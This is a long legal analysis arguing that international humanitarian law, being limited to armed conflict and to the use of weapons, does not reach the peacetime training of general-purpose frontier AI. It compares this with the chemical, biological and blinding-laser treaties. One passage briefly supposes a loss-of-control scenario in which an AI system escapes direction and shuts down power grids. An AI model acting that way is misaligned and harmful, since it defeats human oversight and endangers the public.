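# Why international humanitarian law does not reach the development of general-purpose frontier AI

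## What humanitarian law regulates and how frontier AI is developed

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and customary rules that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it restricts the weapons and tactics each side may use. Frontier AI development is the research, training and testing that produce the most capable general-purpose AI models. Private companies do most of it, in peacetime and for all kinds of customers. IHL becomes relevant when armed forces adopt such a model. Whether it can also apply to the company that trained the model depends on what IHL regulates and how these models are developed.

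### The law and its core rules

States began to write IHL down in the nineteenth century. The Geneva Convention of 1864 dealt with wounded soldiers, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 prohibited small explosive projectiles. The core treaties today are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. The first protects the wounded and sick on land, the second protects the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, the third protects prisoners of war, and the fourth protects civilians. Two Additional Protocols of 1977 supplement the Conventions. Additional Protocol I covers conflicts between states and contains the main treaty rules on how to conduct attacks. Additional Protocol II covers certain conflicts between a government and organised armed groups.

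Customary law matters almost as much as the treaties. *What Is International Humanitarian Law?*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation whose readings of IHL are very influential but do not bind states. In principle, customary law binds all states, including those that never ratified a particular treaty, as well as armed groups in civil wars.

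Three rules govern the conduct of hostilities:

- Distinction: the parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack a military objective if the civilian harm they should foresee is excessive compared with the concrete military gain they expect.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by verifying targets, giving warnings and choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm.

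Proportionality and much of the rule on precautions presuppose a planned attack that someone can still cancel or change. An engineer who filters training data has no target, which suggests that these rules concern something very different from an AI company's ordinary work.

### The law on going to war, and arms control

People easily confuse IHL with two other bodies of law. One is the law on when a state may resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*. The UN Charter forbids a state to use force against another unless it is defending itself against an armed attack or the Security Council has authorised the action. IHL, or *jus in bello*, applies equally to the aggressor and the defender once fighting has begun. The ICRC says the two are separate because IHL aims to limit the suffering of war's victims, whatever the reasons for the war.

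In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a 2025 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink discuss the worry that highly capable general-purpose systems could intensify strategic competition between major military powers. That may be a good reason to restrain the development of such systems, but humanitarian law does not address it, because it regulates how wars are fought rather than whether they start.

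The other neighbouring body of law is arms control and disarmament, the treaties that limit weapons in peace as well as in war. Hayashi (2006), in *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives*, distinguishes it from IHL by the activities each regulates. IHL regulates the use of weapons "without necessarily regulating their possession, development, production or transfer", which fall under arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons.

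IHL and arms control overlap. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines bans their use, which is a rule of IHL, and also their production, stockpiling and transfer, which are matters of arms control; Hayashi calls it a hybrid. The ICRC also lists the conventions on biological and chemical weapons among the treaty sources of IHL. On that broader view, some of IHL does reach the development of weapons, but only the kinds that a treaty names. Hayashi's distinction is more useful for AI because it sorts obligations by what they forbid, so a duty not to use a weapon counts as IHL and a duty not to build it counts as arms control, even where one treaty imposes both.

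### How companies make a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other people can build it into many different products. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act makes generality the core of the definition. It also distinguishes a model from an AI system, since a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

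*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn raw data into a finished product. They first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose.

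Post-training shapes how the base model behaves and gives it much of its skill. Developers train it further on narrower collections of examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. In fields such as mathematics and programming, they also reward correct answers that a computer can check. They test the result and repeat the work until the model meets their specifications. Then they integrate it into a system, often with filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or carry out tasks by itself. They keep monitoring and updating it after release. According to Bengio and colleagues, acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

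A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights and sell access, either through its own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The difference matters when armed forces are among the users, because a company that keeps the weights can, at least in principle, watch for certain uses and cut a customer off. A company cannot recall weights it has published, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from a model released this way and run it where nobody monitors it.

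Frontier AI developers are overwhelmingly private companies. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Industry made 87 of them, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. Academia made one, and the rest came from collaborations between the two or from other bodies. The list is hand-picked, so it is not a census, and it is not limited to frontier models, but industry's lead is so large that a few doubtful entries would not change the result. A rule on how frontier models are developed therefore has to bind companies, either directly or through the states in which they operate.

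This process does not fix what the model is for. The same weights can help a student with an essay and an intelligence analyst with intercepted messages. In *Benchmark II*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Afina and Mannsperger observe that the adaptability that sells AI commercially also attracts armed forces to it. Their historical example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017. The project reportedly began by using a commercial image-recognition algorithm, readily available online, to gather intelligence for missions with uncrewed vehicles. The algorithm did not need a fundamental redesign for this new purpose.

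### Why anyone looks to humanitarian law

*Ending Civilian Suffering* (Docherty 2013) traces how concern for civilian victims, more than states' security interests, led to total bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners make similar humanitarian arguments against autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the ICRC has called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable ones and on any that target people. In 2024, the UN General Assembly recognised that international law applies to every stage of the life of military AI, including research and development (Antonio Coco, in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, 2025). That resolution concerns AI in military settings, so it offers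 little support for using the same law to limit general-purpose models themselves. Boulanin and colleagues find that the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons have kept just as closely to the military domain.

### One model in four stages

An invented example makes it easier to see where a given rule begins to apply. It follows a single model through four stages:

1. Training: in peacetime, a private company trains a general-purpose model for the commercial market.
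2. Release: the company sells access to the public through an app and an API.
3. Adaptation: a defence ministry buys the model and adapts it to military work, with its own data and software.
4. Targeting: during a war, the ministry's forces use the adapted model to rank possible targets, and an officer decides which of them to attack.

The example is a composite, but each of the later stages has a counterpart in recent news. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026 its generative AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The public uses these brands too. Adaptation goes a step beyond such purchases,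 and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models".

Soldiers can start using a newly released AI model before their ministry buys it or any official decides that they should. Afina and Mannsperger report that tens of thousands of military personnel in the Netherlands took up publicly available chatbots on their own initiative, on platforms not designed for sensitive government information. The spread of these tools prompted the development of an equivalent with no internet connection.

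*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool roughly like the one in the example's targeting stage. Software that ranks targets for an officer is a decision-support system, which informs a military decision but leaves it to a person. An autonomous weapon does not need a person to make that decision once someone has switched it on. The example uses decision support because it is a natural use of a general-purpose model and is harder to classify in law than a weapon that fires by itself.

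IHL plainly applies to the targeting stage. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that any use of force must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever technology the forces employ. The dispute is over how much earlier in the sequence the law begins to apply, and three claims would stop it well short of the training stage:

- IHL governs armed conflict and, apart from a few duties that states must carry out in peacetime, does not apply outside it.
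- IHL limits the use of weapons and leaves research and development to other treaties.
- IHL binds states, the parties to a conflict and individuals whose acts have a link to the fighting, and does not bind civilian developers as such.

If all three hold, training a commercial model in peacetime falls outside IHL on every count. Adaptation is harder to classify because a state is preparing the model for use in war, even though that state may be at peace.

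## When an armed conflict exists and what the law requires in peacetime

The Geneva Conventions apply to armed conflicts, a term their drafters deliberately left undefined. Older law had depended on the existence of a "war", which let a government avoid its obligations by insisting that it was only conducting a police action or defending itself. Whether an "armed conflict" exists depends on the facts, whatever the parties call them. Courts and the ICRC have since developed tests for those facts. The first of the three claims, that IHL governs armed conflict and little outside it, depends largely on these tests.

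### Conflicts between states

Article 2 has the same wording in all four Geneva Conventions, so lawyers call it common Article 2. In the fourth, the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949), it covers "all cases of declared war or of any other armed conflict" between states that have joined, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war. It also covers occupation of another state's territory, even if nobody resists.

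Lawyers usually quote the definition of armed conflict from *The Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995), a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Duško Tadić, accused of crimes in the Prijedor region of Bosnia in 1992, argued that there had been no armed conflict at that time and place. The appeals judges said that an armed conflict exists whenever there is "resort to armed force between States" or "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups within a state.

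The first half of this formula is easy to meet. The ICRC's 2024 opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* treats even a minor skirmish between two states' forces, or an attack that the other side never answers, as potentially enough. But the force must be hostile and come from a state. Private persons acting on their own cannot start an international armed conflict, and neither can a mistake or the sale of military equipment to a country at war.

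The International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) sets a higher threshold, concluding that fighting between states must also reach some intensity because governments do not usually treat border clashes as armed conflicts. The least violent episode it found that a court or similar body had classed as an armed conflict was a thirty-hour battle between Argentine forces and armed militants. Both positions have a humanitarian basis, since the ICRC holds that the Conventions protect people from the first shot, while the Association worried that governments gain wider powers to kill and detain as soon as a conflict exists. The dispute makes no difference for a training run, because on either view an armed conflict requires the use of armed force.

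### Conflicts with armed groups

Common Article 3 sets minimum rules for non-international conflicts, such as civil wars. The threshold here is higher, because the armed group must be organised and the violence must be intense. The ICRC's indicators of organisation include a command structure, disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire. Its indicators of intensity include the number and length of the clashes, the weapons used, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who flee. No single indicator is decisive, but the ICRC considers it extremely unlikely that one isolated use of force would be enough.

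The organisational indicators are used to judge whether a group's armed forces are organised. An AI company would meet some of them, because it has a headquarters, a chain of command and people who can negotiate agreements, but that does not make a company without armed forces a party to a conflict.

### The link between an act and a conflict

The ICTY held in Tadić that once a conflict exists, IHL applies throughout the territory of the warring states or, in an internal conflict, throughout the territory a party controls, even where there is no fighting. That area can include a data centre hundreds of kilometres from the front. But IHL governs an act there only if the act has a link to the conflict, which lawyers call a nexus, so a burglary in the capital does not become a war crime merely because it happens during a war.

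The tribunal explained this link in 2002, when Dragoljub Kunarac and two other Bosnian Serb soldiers appealed against their convictions for crimes that included rape and torture. They argued that the laws of war prohibit only acts specific to wartime. The ICTY disagreed. The conflict need not have caused the crime, but it must at least have played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability to commit it, the decision to commit it, the manner of committing it or its purpose. Judges may consider, among other factors, whether:

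- the perpetrator is a combatant;
- the victim is a non-combatant;
- the victim belongs to the opposing side;
- the act serves the ultimate goal of a military campaign;
- the perpetrator committed the act as part of, or in the context of, official duties.

This is a test for war crimes, and it fits commercial research awkwardly because a training run has no obvious victim. But the ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) applies much the same idea to civilian conduct in general. The ICRC says IHL covers what civilians do in the context of an armed conflict and in association with it, and it expressly includes employees of technology companies. An employee who carries out a cyber operation against one side's enemy must respect the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Whether IHL covers someone's work therefore depends on how the work relates to the fighting, even if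 they work for a civilian company.

### A training run in three settings

Suppose the company in the earlier example trains its model in a state at peace. There is no armed conflict, so the training cannot have a nexus with one. A later sale to a foreign army at war would not change this, because supplying equipment is not a resort to force.

Outside help can make a state a party to an existing war. The ICRC argues that a state joins a conflict between a government and an armed group if it pools its military resources with one side and its support directly affects the other side's operations, for instance through shared planning or intelligence. Support that only helps the recipient build up its military capabilities is not enough. Giving an ally a general-purpose model looks like this second kind of support, at least until someone starts running it for the ally's operations. The test covers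 states, international organisations and armed groups, so it would not make the developer a party.

The same company might instead be in a state at war, still training a civilian model for commercial customers. IHL then applies in the state's territory, at least if the war is with another state. If the state is fighting an armed group abroad, the ICRC regards it as unsettled whether IHL applies back home, though it sees good reasons to think so. Even if IHL does apply, the training lacks the required nexus to the conflict. The engineers are not combatants and have no official military duties, and the model does not serve a military campaign. The company would have trained it for the same customers without the war, so the conflict did not play a substantial part in the decision.

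In this setting, IHL does regulate how the enemy may treat the company. Its offices and staff are civilian, and the enemy may not attack them unless they lose that protection. The ICRC warns that technology companies may not realise how commercial ties with armed forces can affect their protection. Once a conflict breaks out, a contract for cloud storage or cyber security can raise doubts about whether their assets and staff are protected.

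In the third and hardest setting, a state at war commissions a model for its own forces, and the company trains it to their specifications. The project exists because of the war and the model serves the military campaign, so a court could well find a nexus to the conflict.

But conduct is not unlawful merely because it has a nexus to an armed conflict. To prosecute a war crime, the ICTY separately required that the accused had infringed a rule of IHL. The core rules on hostilities concern attacks, and the engineers are not carrying out an attack when they train the model. If they trained it specifically to pick out civilians as targets, the question would be whether they were complicit in the later attacks. IHL contains no general rule against building a capable military model during a war. The state may have to review the model as a new weapon, means or method of warfare, but that duty also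 applies in peacetime.

### Duties that bind in peacetime

IHL also imposes some duties in peacetime. Common Article 2 opens with the words "In addition to the provisions which shall be implemented in peacetime", and the ICRC accepts that, strictly speaking, IHL does not apply only during armed conflicts. D'Cunha, Ferraro and de Saint Maurice (2024), legal advisers to the ICRC, qualify the limit to armed conflict with the word "largely". Whether any of the peacetime duties covers a technology that may later help to fight a war depends on what those duties are.

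| Duty | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the law (Article 144 of the Fourth Convention and equivalents) | States | Spread knowledge of the Conventions, include them in military instruction and, if possible, in civil instruction |
| Legal advisers (Article 82 of Additional Protocol I) | States | Make advisers available to military commanders |
| Penal legislation (Article 146 of the Fourth Convention and equivalents) | States | Pass laws that punish grave breaches, search for suspects, and try or extradite them |
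| Weapons reviews (Article 36 of Additional Protocol I) | States that have joined the Protocol | Assess whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful |
| Precautions against the effects of attacks (Article 58 of Additional Protocol I) | Parties to a conflict, which often need to prepare in peacetime | As far as feasible, keep civilians and military objectives apart |
| Respecting and ensuring respect (common Article 1) | States | Respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them "in all circumstances" |
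| Bans on possessing certain weapons | States that have joined the treaty concerned | Not stockpile the weapons it names, such as anti-personnel mines or biological weapons |

None of these duties falls directly on a company that trains a civilian model. Several come from Additional Protocol I, which the United States has never ratified. Many of the leading developers are based there.

Teaching is the duty that extends furthest into civilian life. The ICRC's *The Obligation to Disseminate International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends courses in law faculties and schools of public administration, and teaching of the general principles in secondary schools. A government could add courses for AI engineers on what the law forbids in war, but the duty to teach the law would not restrict which models they train.

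The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, in a handbook for legislators, stresses that states must implement IHL in peacetime if it is to be effective in wartime. States have a duty to punish grave breaches, so their parliaments need to pass the necessary criminal laws before any war. Grave breaches are violations such as the wilful killing or torture of people whom the Conventions protect, and in Tadić's case the ICTY tied that protection to people and property caught up in an international armed conflict. A grave breach can therefore happen only in connection with a war, even though the law against it is in force in peacetime.

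The rules on precautions against the effects of attacks might affect where an AI company builds its data centres. Article 58 applies to the parties to a conflict, but a government cannot easily move a barracks once the shelling starts, so it has to consider location beforehand. Similarly, the 1949 *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* allows states to set up safety zones for the sick and the elderly in peacetime and recommends placing hospitals as far as possible from military objectives. A data centre that runs targeting software for an army could become a military objective, which is a reason not to build it next to a housing estate. These rules do not affect how large or capable a model the company may train there.

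The remaining two duties are harder to dismiss and need separate analysis. A weapons review can begin while a weapon is still under development, and the duty to ensure respect is vague enough that someone could read it as requiring states to supervise companies. But both duties bind the state in the first instance, and neither makes the rest of IHL apply in peacetime.

A critic could also appeal to the purpose behind the list of peacetime provisions, but this is a good argument for a new rule and a weak reading of the existing one. The ICRC explains that states must teach IHL in peacetime because it would be too late to begin once a war had started. It could likewise be too late to fix a model, because the developer may have finished training it months before an officer uses it to rank targets, and some of its flaws may be hard to remove. But Common Article 2 distinguishes the provisions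 that apply in peacetime from the conditions under which the Convention as a whole applies. That distinction would have little point if a good practical reason were enough to move any other provision into peacetime.

### AI catastrophes and the threshold of armed conflict

Many of the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI could happen without a war. The scale of a disaster does not determine its legal classification. A death toll can help show that fighting with an armed group is intense, but only where there is fighting.

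In a loss of control, an AI system acts in ways that nobody can direct or stop. If such a system shut down power grids in several countries and thousands of people died, no state would have resorted to force against another. This would be true even if a government laboratory had built the system, because the ICRC does not count force that results from a mistake. The system also does not look much like an organised armed group, and it fits that category even less well than groups of people who organise entirely online. Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*, notes that lawyers already struggle with these online groups, partly because it is unclear how such a group would enforce the law among its members.

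If a state affected by such an accident blamed a rival and bombed its data centres, the bombing would start an international armed conflict, whatever the state's reasons for using force. IHL would govern the bombing and the fighting that followed, but it would not apply retrospectively to the accident.

Criminal misuse also usually falls outside IHL. A person who uses a model to help make a pathogen, or to extort money from hospitals, is acting privately, so there is no conflict between states. A lone criminal is not an organised armed group either. The International Law Association found that states have refused to recognise even considerable violence by criminal gangs as armed conflict. Ordinary criminal law applies, and for most purposes it works better because it can punish preparation as well as the act.

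IHL governs an attack by an armed group already fighting a government, whether or not the group uses AI. If a foreign state has "overall control" of the group, the ICRC treats the fighting as a conflict between that state and the state the group is fighting. Overall control means that the foreign state helps plan or coordinate the group's military activity, as well as paying and equipping it.

A state's AI-enabled cyberattack is the most likely of these cases to start an armed conflict. If it makes a power station explode and kills the workers, most experts would treat it like a bombing. The law is unsettled if it turns off the electricity for two days without breaking anything. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether an "attack" requires physical damage. Those who counted a loss of function as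 damage could not agree on how much was needed. Schmitt thinks that any cyber operation that qualifies as an attack is enough to start an international armed conflict, but concedes in Just Security that this leaves the threshold unresolved.

D'Cunha, Ferraro and Rodenhäuser write in *'Hybrid threats', 'grey zones', 'competition', and 'proxies'* that espionage and election meddling do not by themselves start an armed conflict, and that only peacetime rules apply to hostile acts that neither start one nor take place in the context of one. Once an armed conflict is under way, IHL also governs cyber operations connected with it, even those too minor to have started it.

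If the cyberattack does start a war, the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* applies "from the outset" of the conflict, which begins with the attack, not with the training run that made it possible. Training a commercial model would also fail the nexus test, because a conflict that did not yet exist can hardly have played a substantial part in how a company trained its model the year before.

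The case is less clear if the attacking state had the model built for this operation, because the planned war was then the reason for building it. Even so, the rules on conducting hostilities would apply only once the war began. Before that, the state would have had its peacetime duties, chiefly the weapons review. But if the company's engineers retrain the model during the war so that one side's hackers can find more targets, that is new conduct, carried out in the context of an armed conflict and associated with it.

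## Why the law limits the use of weapons and leaves research to other treaties

The absence of a war is one reason IHL does not cover a commercial training run. The second of the three claims is that IHL limits the use of weapons and leaves research and development to other treaties. If that is right, IHL would not cover the training even during a war. The wording of the treaties largely supports this claim.

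### Weapons that are unlawful in themselves

Additional Protocol I contains the general rules. Article 35 prohibits states from employing weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning weapons that injure soldiers more than is needed to put them out of action. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited.

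A weapon is unlawful in itself if using it as intended always breaks one of these rules. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews gives poison as an example, along with any weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. Other weapons are lawful, but people can use them unlawfully. Shooting a civilian with a rifle is a crime, for example, and a bomb with a very wide blast may be lawful against warships at sea but unlawful against a single gun in a crowded town. The guide tells states to consider a weapon's normal or expected use and not every possible misuse, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon.

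Even if a general-purpose model counted as a weapon, using it would not inevitably cause unlawful harm. Its normal uses include translating documents, writing software and summarising reports, and even an army would use it for much of its paperwork. None of this injures anyone. An officer could use the model to pick out civilians as targets, but IHL would then prohibit that use of the model, as it would prohibit shooting civilians with a rifle.

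A better argument is that AI models make mistakes nobody can predict, so an officer who relies on one cannot reliably direct an attack at a military objective. This could be true of a particular targeting system. If the ministry's adapted model in the earlier example confused homes with barracks so often that its lists were no better than guesswork, attacks based on those lists would be indiscriminate, and lawyers might well condemn the whole system. Their objection would apply to that system, with its data and its task, and not to the company's original weights, which other customers would still be using to translate documents.

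Even when a weapon is unlawful in itself, Article 35 prohibits only its use. A government that developed a needlessly cruel bullet but never used it would not have broken that article, although Article 36 would have required it to review the bullet's legality during development.

The drafters stopped there because disarmament was outside the scope of their talks in the 1970s. *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* (Dienelt, 2018) describes proposals from those talks for new bodies to examine weapons, including a committee of 31 states that would recommend restrictions on particular ones. Opponents objected that such proposals could imply disarmament. Even the draft article on the committee concerned only restrictions on "the use of certain conventional weapons". States took up such restrictions separately and adopted the CCW in 1980.

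### The Nuclear Weapons opinion of 1996

If the general rules of IHL could outlaw any weapon completely, they would most obviously outlaw nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, whether international law ever permits their threat or use. In its advisory opinion, the ICJ (1996) accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and that nobody can contain their effects in space or time.

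The judges found no specific ban on using nuclear weapons in any general treaty or in customary law. States had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, such as those on biological and chemical weapons. The Court then applied the general rules of IHL and concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to them. But it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it.

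The limits on making nuclear weapons came from other treaties. The Court listed some that restrict manufacture and possession, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and others that restrict testing or deployment. It did not derive any such limit from IHL, even from the Martens Clause, which it called an effective way of dealing with fast-changing military technology. This omission is weak evidence by itself, because the General Assembly had not asked about manufacture.

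Some states argued that the treaties on making, testing and deploying nuclear weapons pointed to an emerging ban on all use. The Court replied that treaties dealing only with those activities might foreshadow a general ban on use, but did not amount to one. Inferring a ban on development from a limit on use is harder still, because a country can easily develop something and never use it, whereas it can hardly use a weapon that it may not own.

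Some states also argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The Court answered that this depended on the particular use of force the state possessing them had in mind. It was applying the UN Charter, so even this attempt to restrict possession relied on the law on when states may go to war.

The Court also found in the opinion that the illegality of using certain weapons comes from prohibitions, not from a lack of authorisation. A state therefore does not need a rule of international law that permits a new kind of weapon, and anyone who thinks the weapon is unlawful has to identify the rule that forbids it. It would be odd to hold a civilian AI model to a stricter standard.

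### The blinding laser protocol

In 1995 states added a protocol on blinding laser weapons to the CCW, the framework in which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, writes that this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon before anyone used it on the battlefield. Production was about to begin, so a ban on production could have prevented the weapon from spreading at all.

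The negotiators of the protocol on blinding laser weapons considered banning production. An early draft included the word "produce" in square brackets, which usually mark text the parties have not agreed on. Ten states wanted a production ban. Four spoke against it, arguing that it would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate the issue. The chairman also thought it would need intrusive inspections. The final protocol prohibits using blinding laser weapons and, on Austria's initiative, transferring them, but it does not prohibit developing or producing them. In their final declaration, the states recognised the need for a "total prohibition", which suggests that they knew they had not yet achieved one.

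Austria also wanted the protocol to apply in peacetime. Seven states preferred the phrase "in all circumstances", but the conference limited the protocol to armed conflicts between states and within them.

The protocol also shows how states treat technology with legitimate uses. Armies already used lasers that measured distances and marked targets but could blind someone by accident. The ban therefore covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took this to mean lasers designed only for that purpose, while the United States included lasers designed to blind as one of several functions. The final text explicitly adopts the American reading. A range-finder that could blind a soldier is still lawful, because nobody designed it to do so. A general-purpose model is much more like the range-finder than the blinding weapon.

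A ban on use can still discourage development. As the negotiations ended, the US Department of Defense had the army stop work on a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. An army has little reason to pay for a weapon that it may not use or sell. But a ban on using general-purpose AI in war would do little to slow its development, because developers could still sell their models to civilian customers.

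### Treaties that do ban development

Chemical and biological weapons show how much difference a development ban makes. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Britain, which joined in 1930, could therefore test anthrax bombs on a Scottish island in 1942 without violating the Protocol. States banned the development of biological weapons in a 1972 treaty and of chemical weapons in a 1993 treaty.

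| Treaty | Bans use? | Bans development and production? | Bans transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925), on chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Not expressly, but it reinforces the 1925 ban | Yes | Yes |
| Additional Protocol I (1977), general rules on weapons | Yes, if the weapon is indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering | No, but states must review new weapons | No |
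| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Treaties that ban the development of a weapon do so explicitly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, promise never "to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons". This promise applies in all circumstances, in peace as well as war.

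The promise binds states, which must then extend it to people and companies through their own criminal law. *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), says national law must apply the ban to "any natural and legal person", which includes companies. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* applies to everyone in India, to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign subsidiaries of Indian companies. The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons also require their members to impose criminal penalties.

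National enforcement of the Chemical Weapons Convention is incomplete. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of the convention's 193 members had passed implementing laws by July 2025. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, including penalties and jurisdiction over crimes abroad. The other 27 members had passed no law or had not told the OPCW about one. These figures rely mostly on governments' own reports.

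Still, unlike the law of war crimes, such a law can make chemists criminally liable as soon as they start making nerve agent for a weapon, even if no war follows. International law can therefore reach private research in peacetime if states agree on what to ban and write it into a treaty.

### The general purpose criterion

For chemicals, agreeing on what to ban was difficult, because industry needs many dangerous ones. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies have also used it to choke soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, which makes the status of a toxic chemical depend mainly on what someone intends to do with it. Under the definition published by the OPCW, there are three steps:

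1. Is the substance a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one? A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.
2. What is it for? The Convention permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity.
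3. Do the type and the quantity fit that purpose? A few grams of nerve agent may be reasonable for testing gas masks, but fifty tonnes are not.

The Biological Weapons Convention similarly prohibits germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Neither treaty needs an amendment to cover a new poison, because their definitions do not depend on a list of known substances.

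The test for munitions and other equipment is narrower and depends on design. A shell is a chemical weapon if it is "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment counts as one if it is specifically designed for use directly with such munitions.

Model weights are numbers in a file, so they are neither a toxic chemical nor a germ, and a general-purpose model is not equipment specifically designed for use with chemical munitions. Even if states wrote a new treaty that applied the general purpose criterion to weights, it would exempt the company in the earlier example, because the company trained its model for the commercial market, which is a peaceful purpose. The exemption would hold even if the model could explain how to make a nerve agent and the company knew that some users might ask. A chlorine manufacturer also knows that a customer could misuse its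 product, but it does not make chlorine for that purpose.

Suppose a government obtains a copy of the weights and trains it further to design nerve agents for artillery shells. The new treaty would cover this copy, because the government intends to use it for a banned weapon, but the company's copy would remain lawful. The treaty might even treat two identical files differently, just as a tank of chlorine can be lawful at a waterworks and a chemical weapon at an army depot.

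The Convention would already prohibit the government's project, because designing a nerve agent for artillery shells is part of developing a chemical weapon, whether or not the designers use an AI model. National law could also punish a company that knowingly trained a model for the project. A model that a defence laboratory trained to help find antidotes would be lawful, because it would serve a protective purpose.

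The third step is harder to apply to AI. Quantity helps inspectors notice when someone is lying about a chemical's purpose, but a single copy of a model is enough for almost any purpose. Inspectors would have to rely on the model's type instead, for instance by checking whether the developer had trained it on data with no plausible civilian use.

A bigger problem with restricting frontier AI in this way is that many of the concerns about frontier models relate to what they can do, whatever their developers intended. Boulanin and colleagues think people can repurpose many, if not most, peaceful AI applications for harmful ends. The general purpose criterion would exempt these applications until someone repurposed them.

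Besides its ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare certain chemical plants and open them to inspection, even when the plants serve peaceful purposes. The OPCW counts 126 members that have adopted at least one of the measures this system requires. The system is probably a better precedent for AI than the ban, but it depends on agreed lists of chemicals and production thresholds, and there is no such international agreement for AI models.

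It is also unclear whether the existing bodies could take on the job. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief, warns that they may lack the expertise to assess a general-purpose model with abilities in several fields. The OPCW has since had a group of experts study AI, but the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left the political ones to the organisation's head and member states, according to the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

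### Do the humanitarian treaties blur the line?

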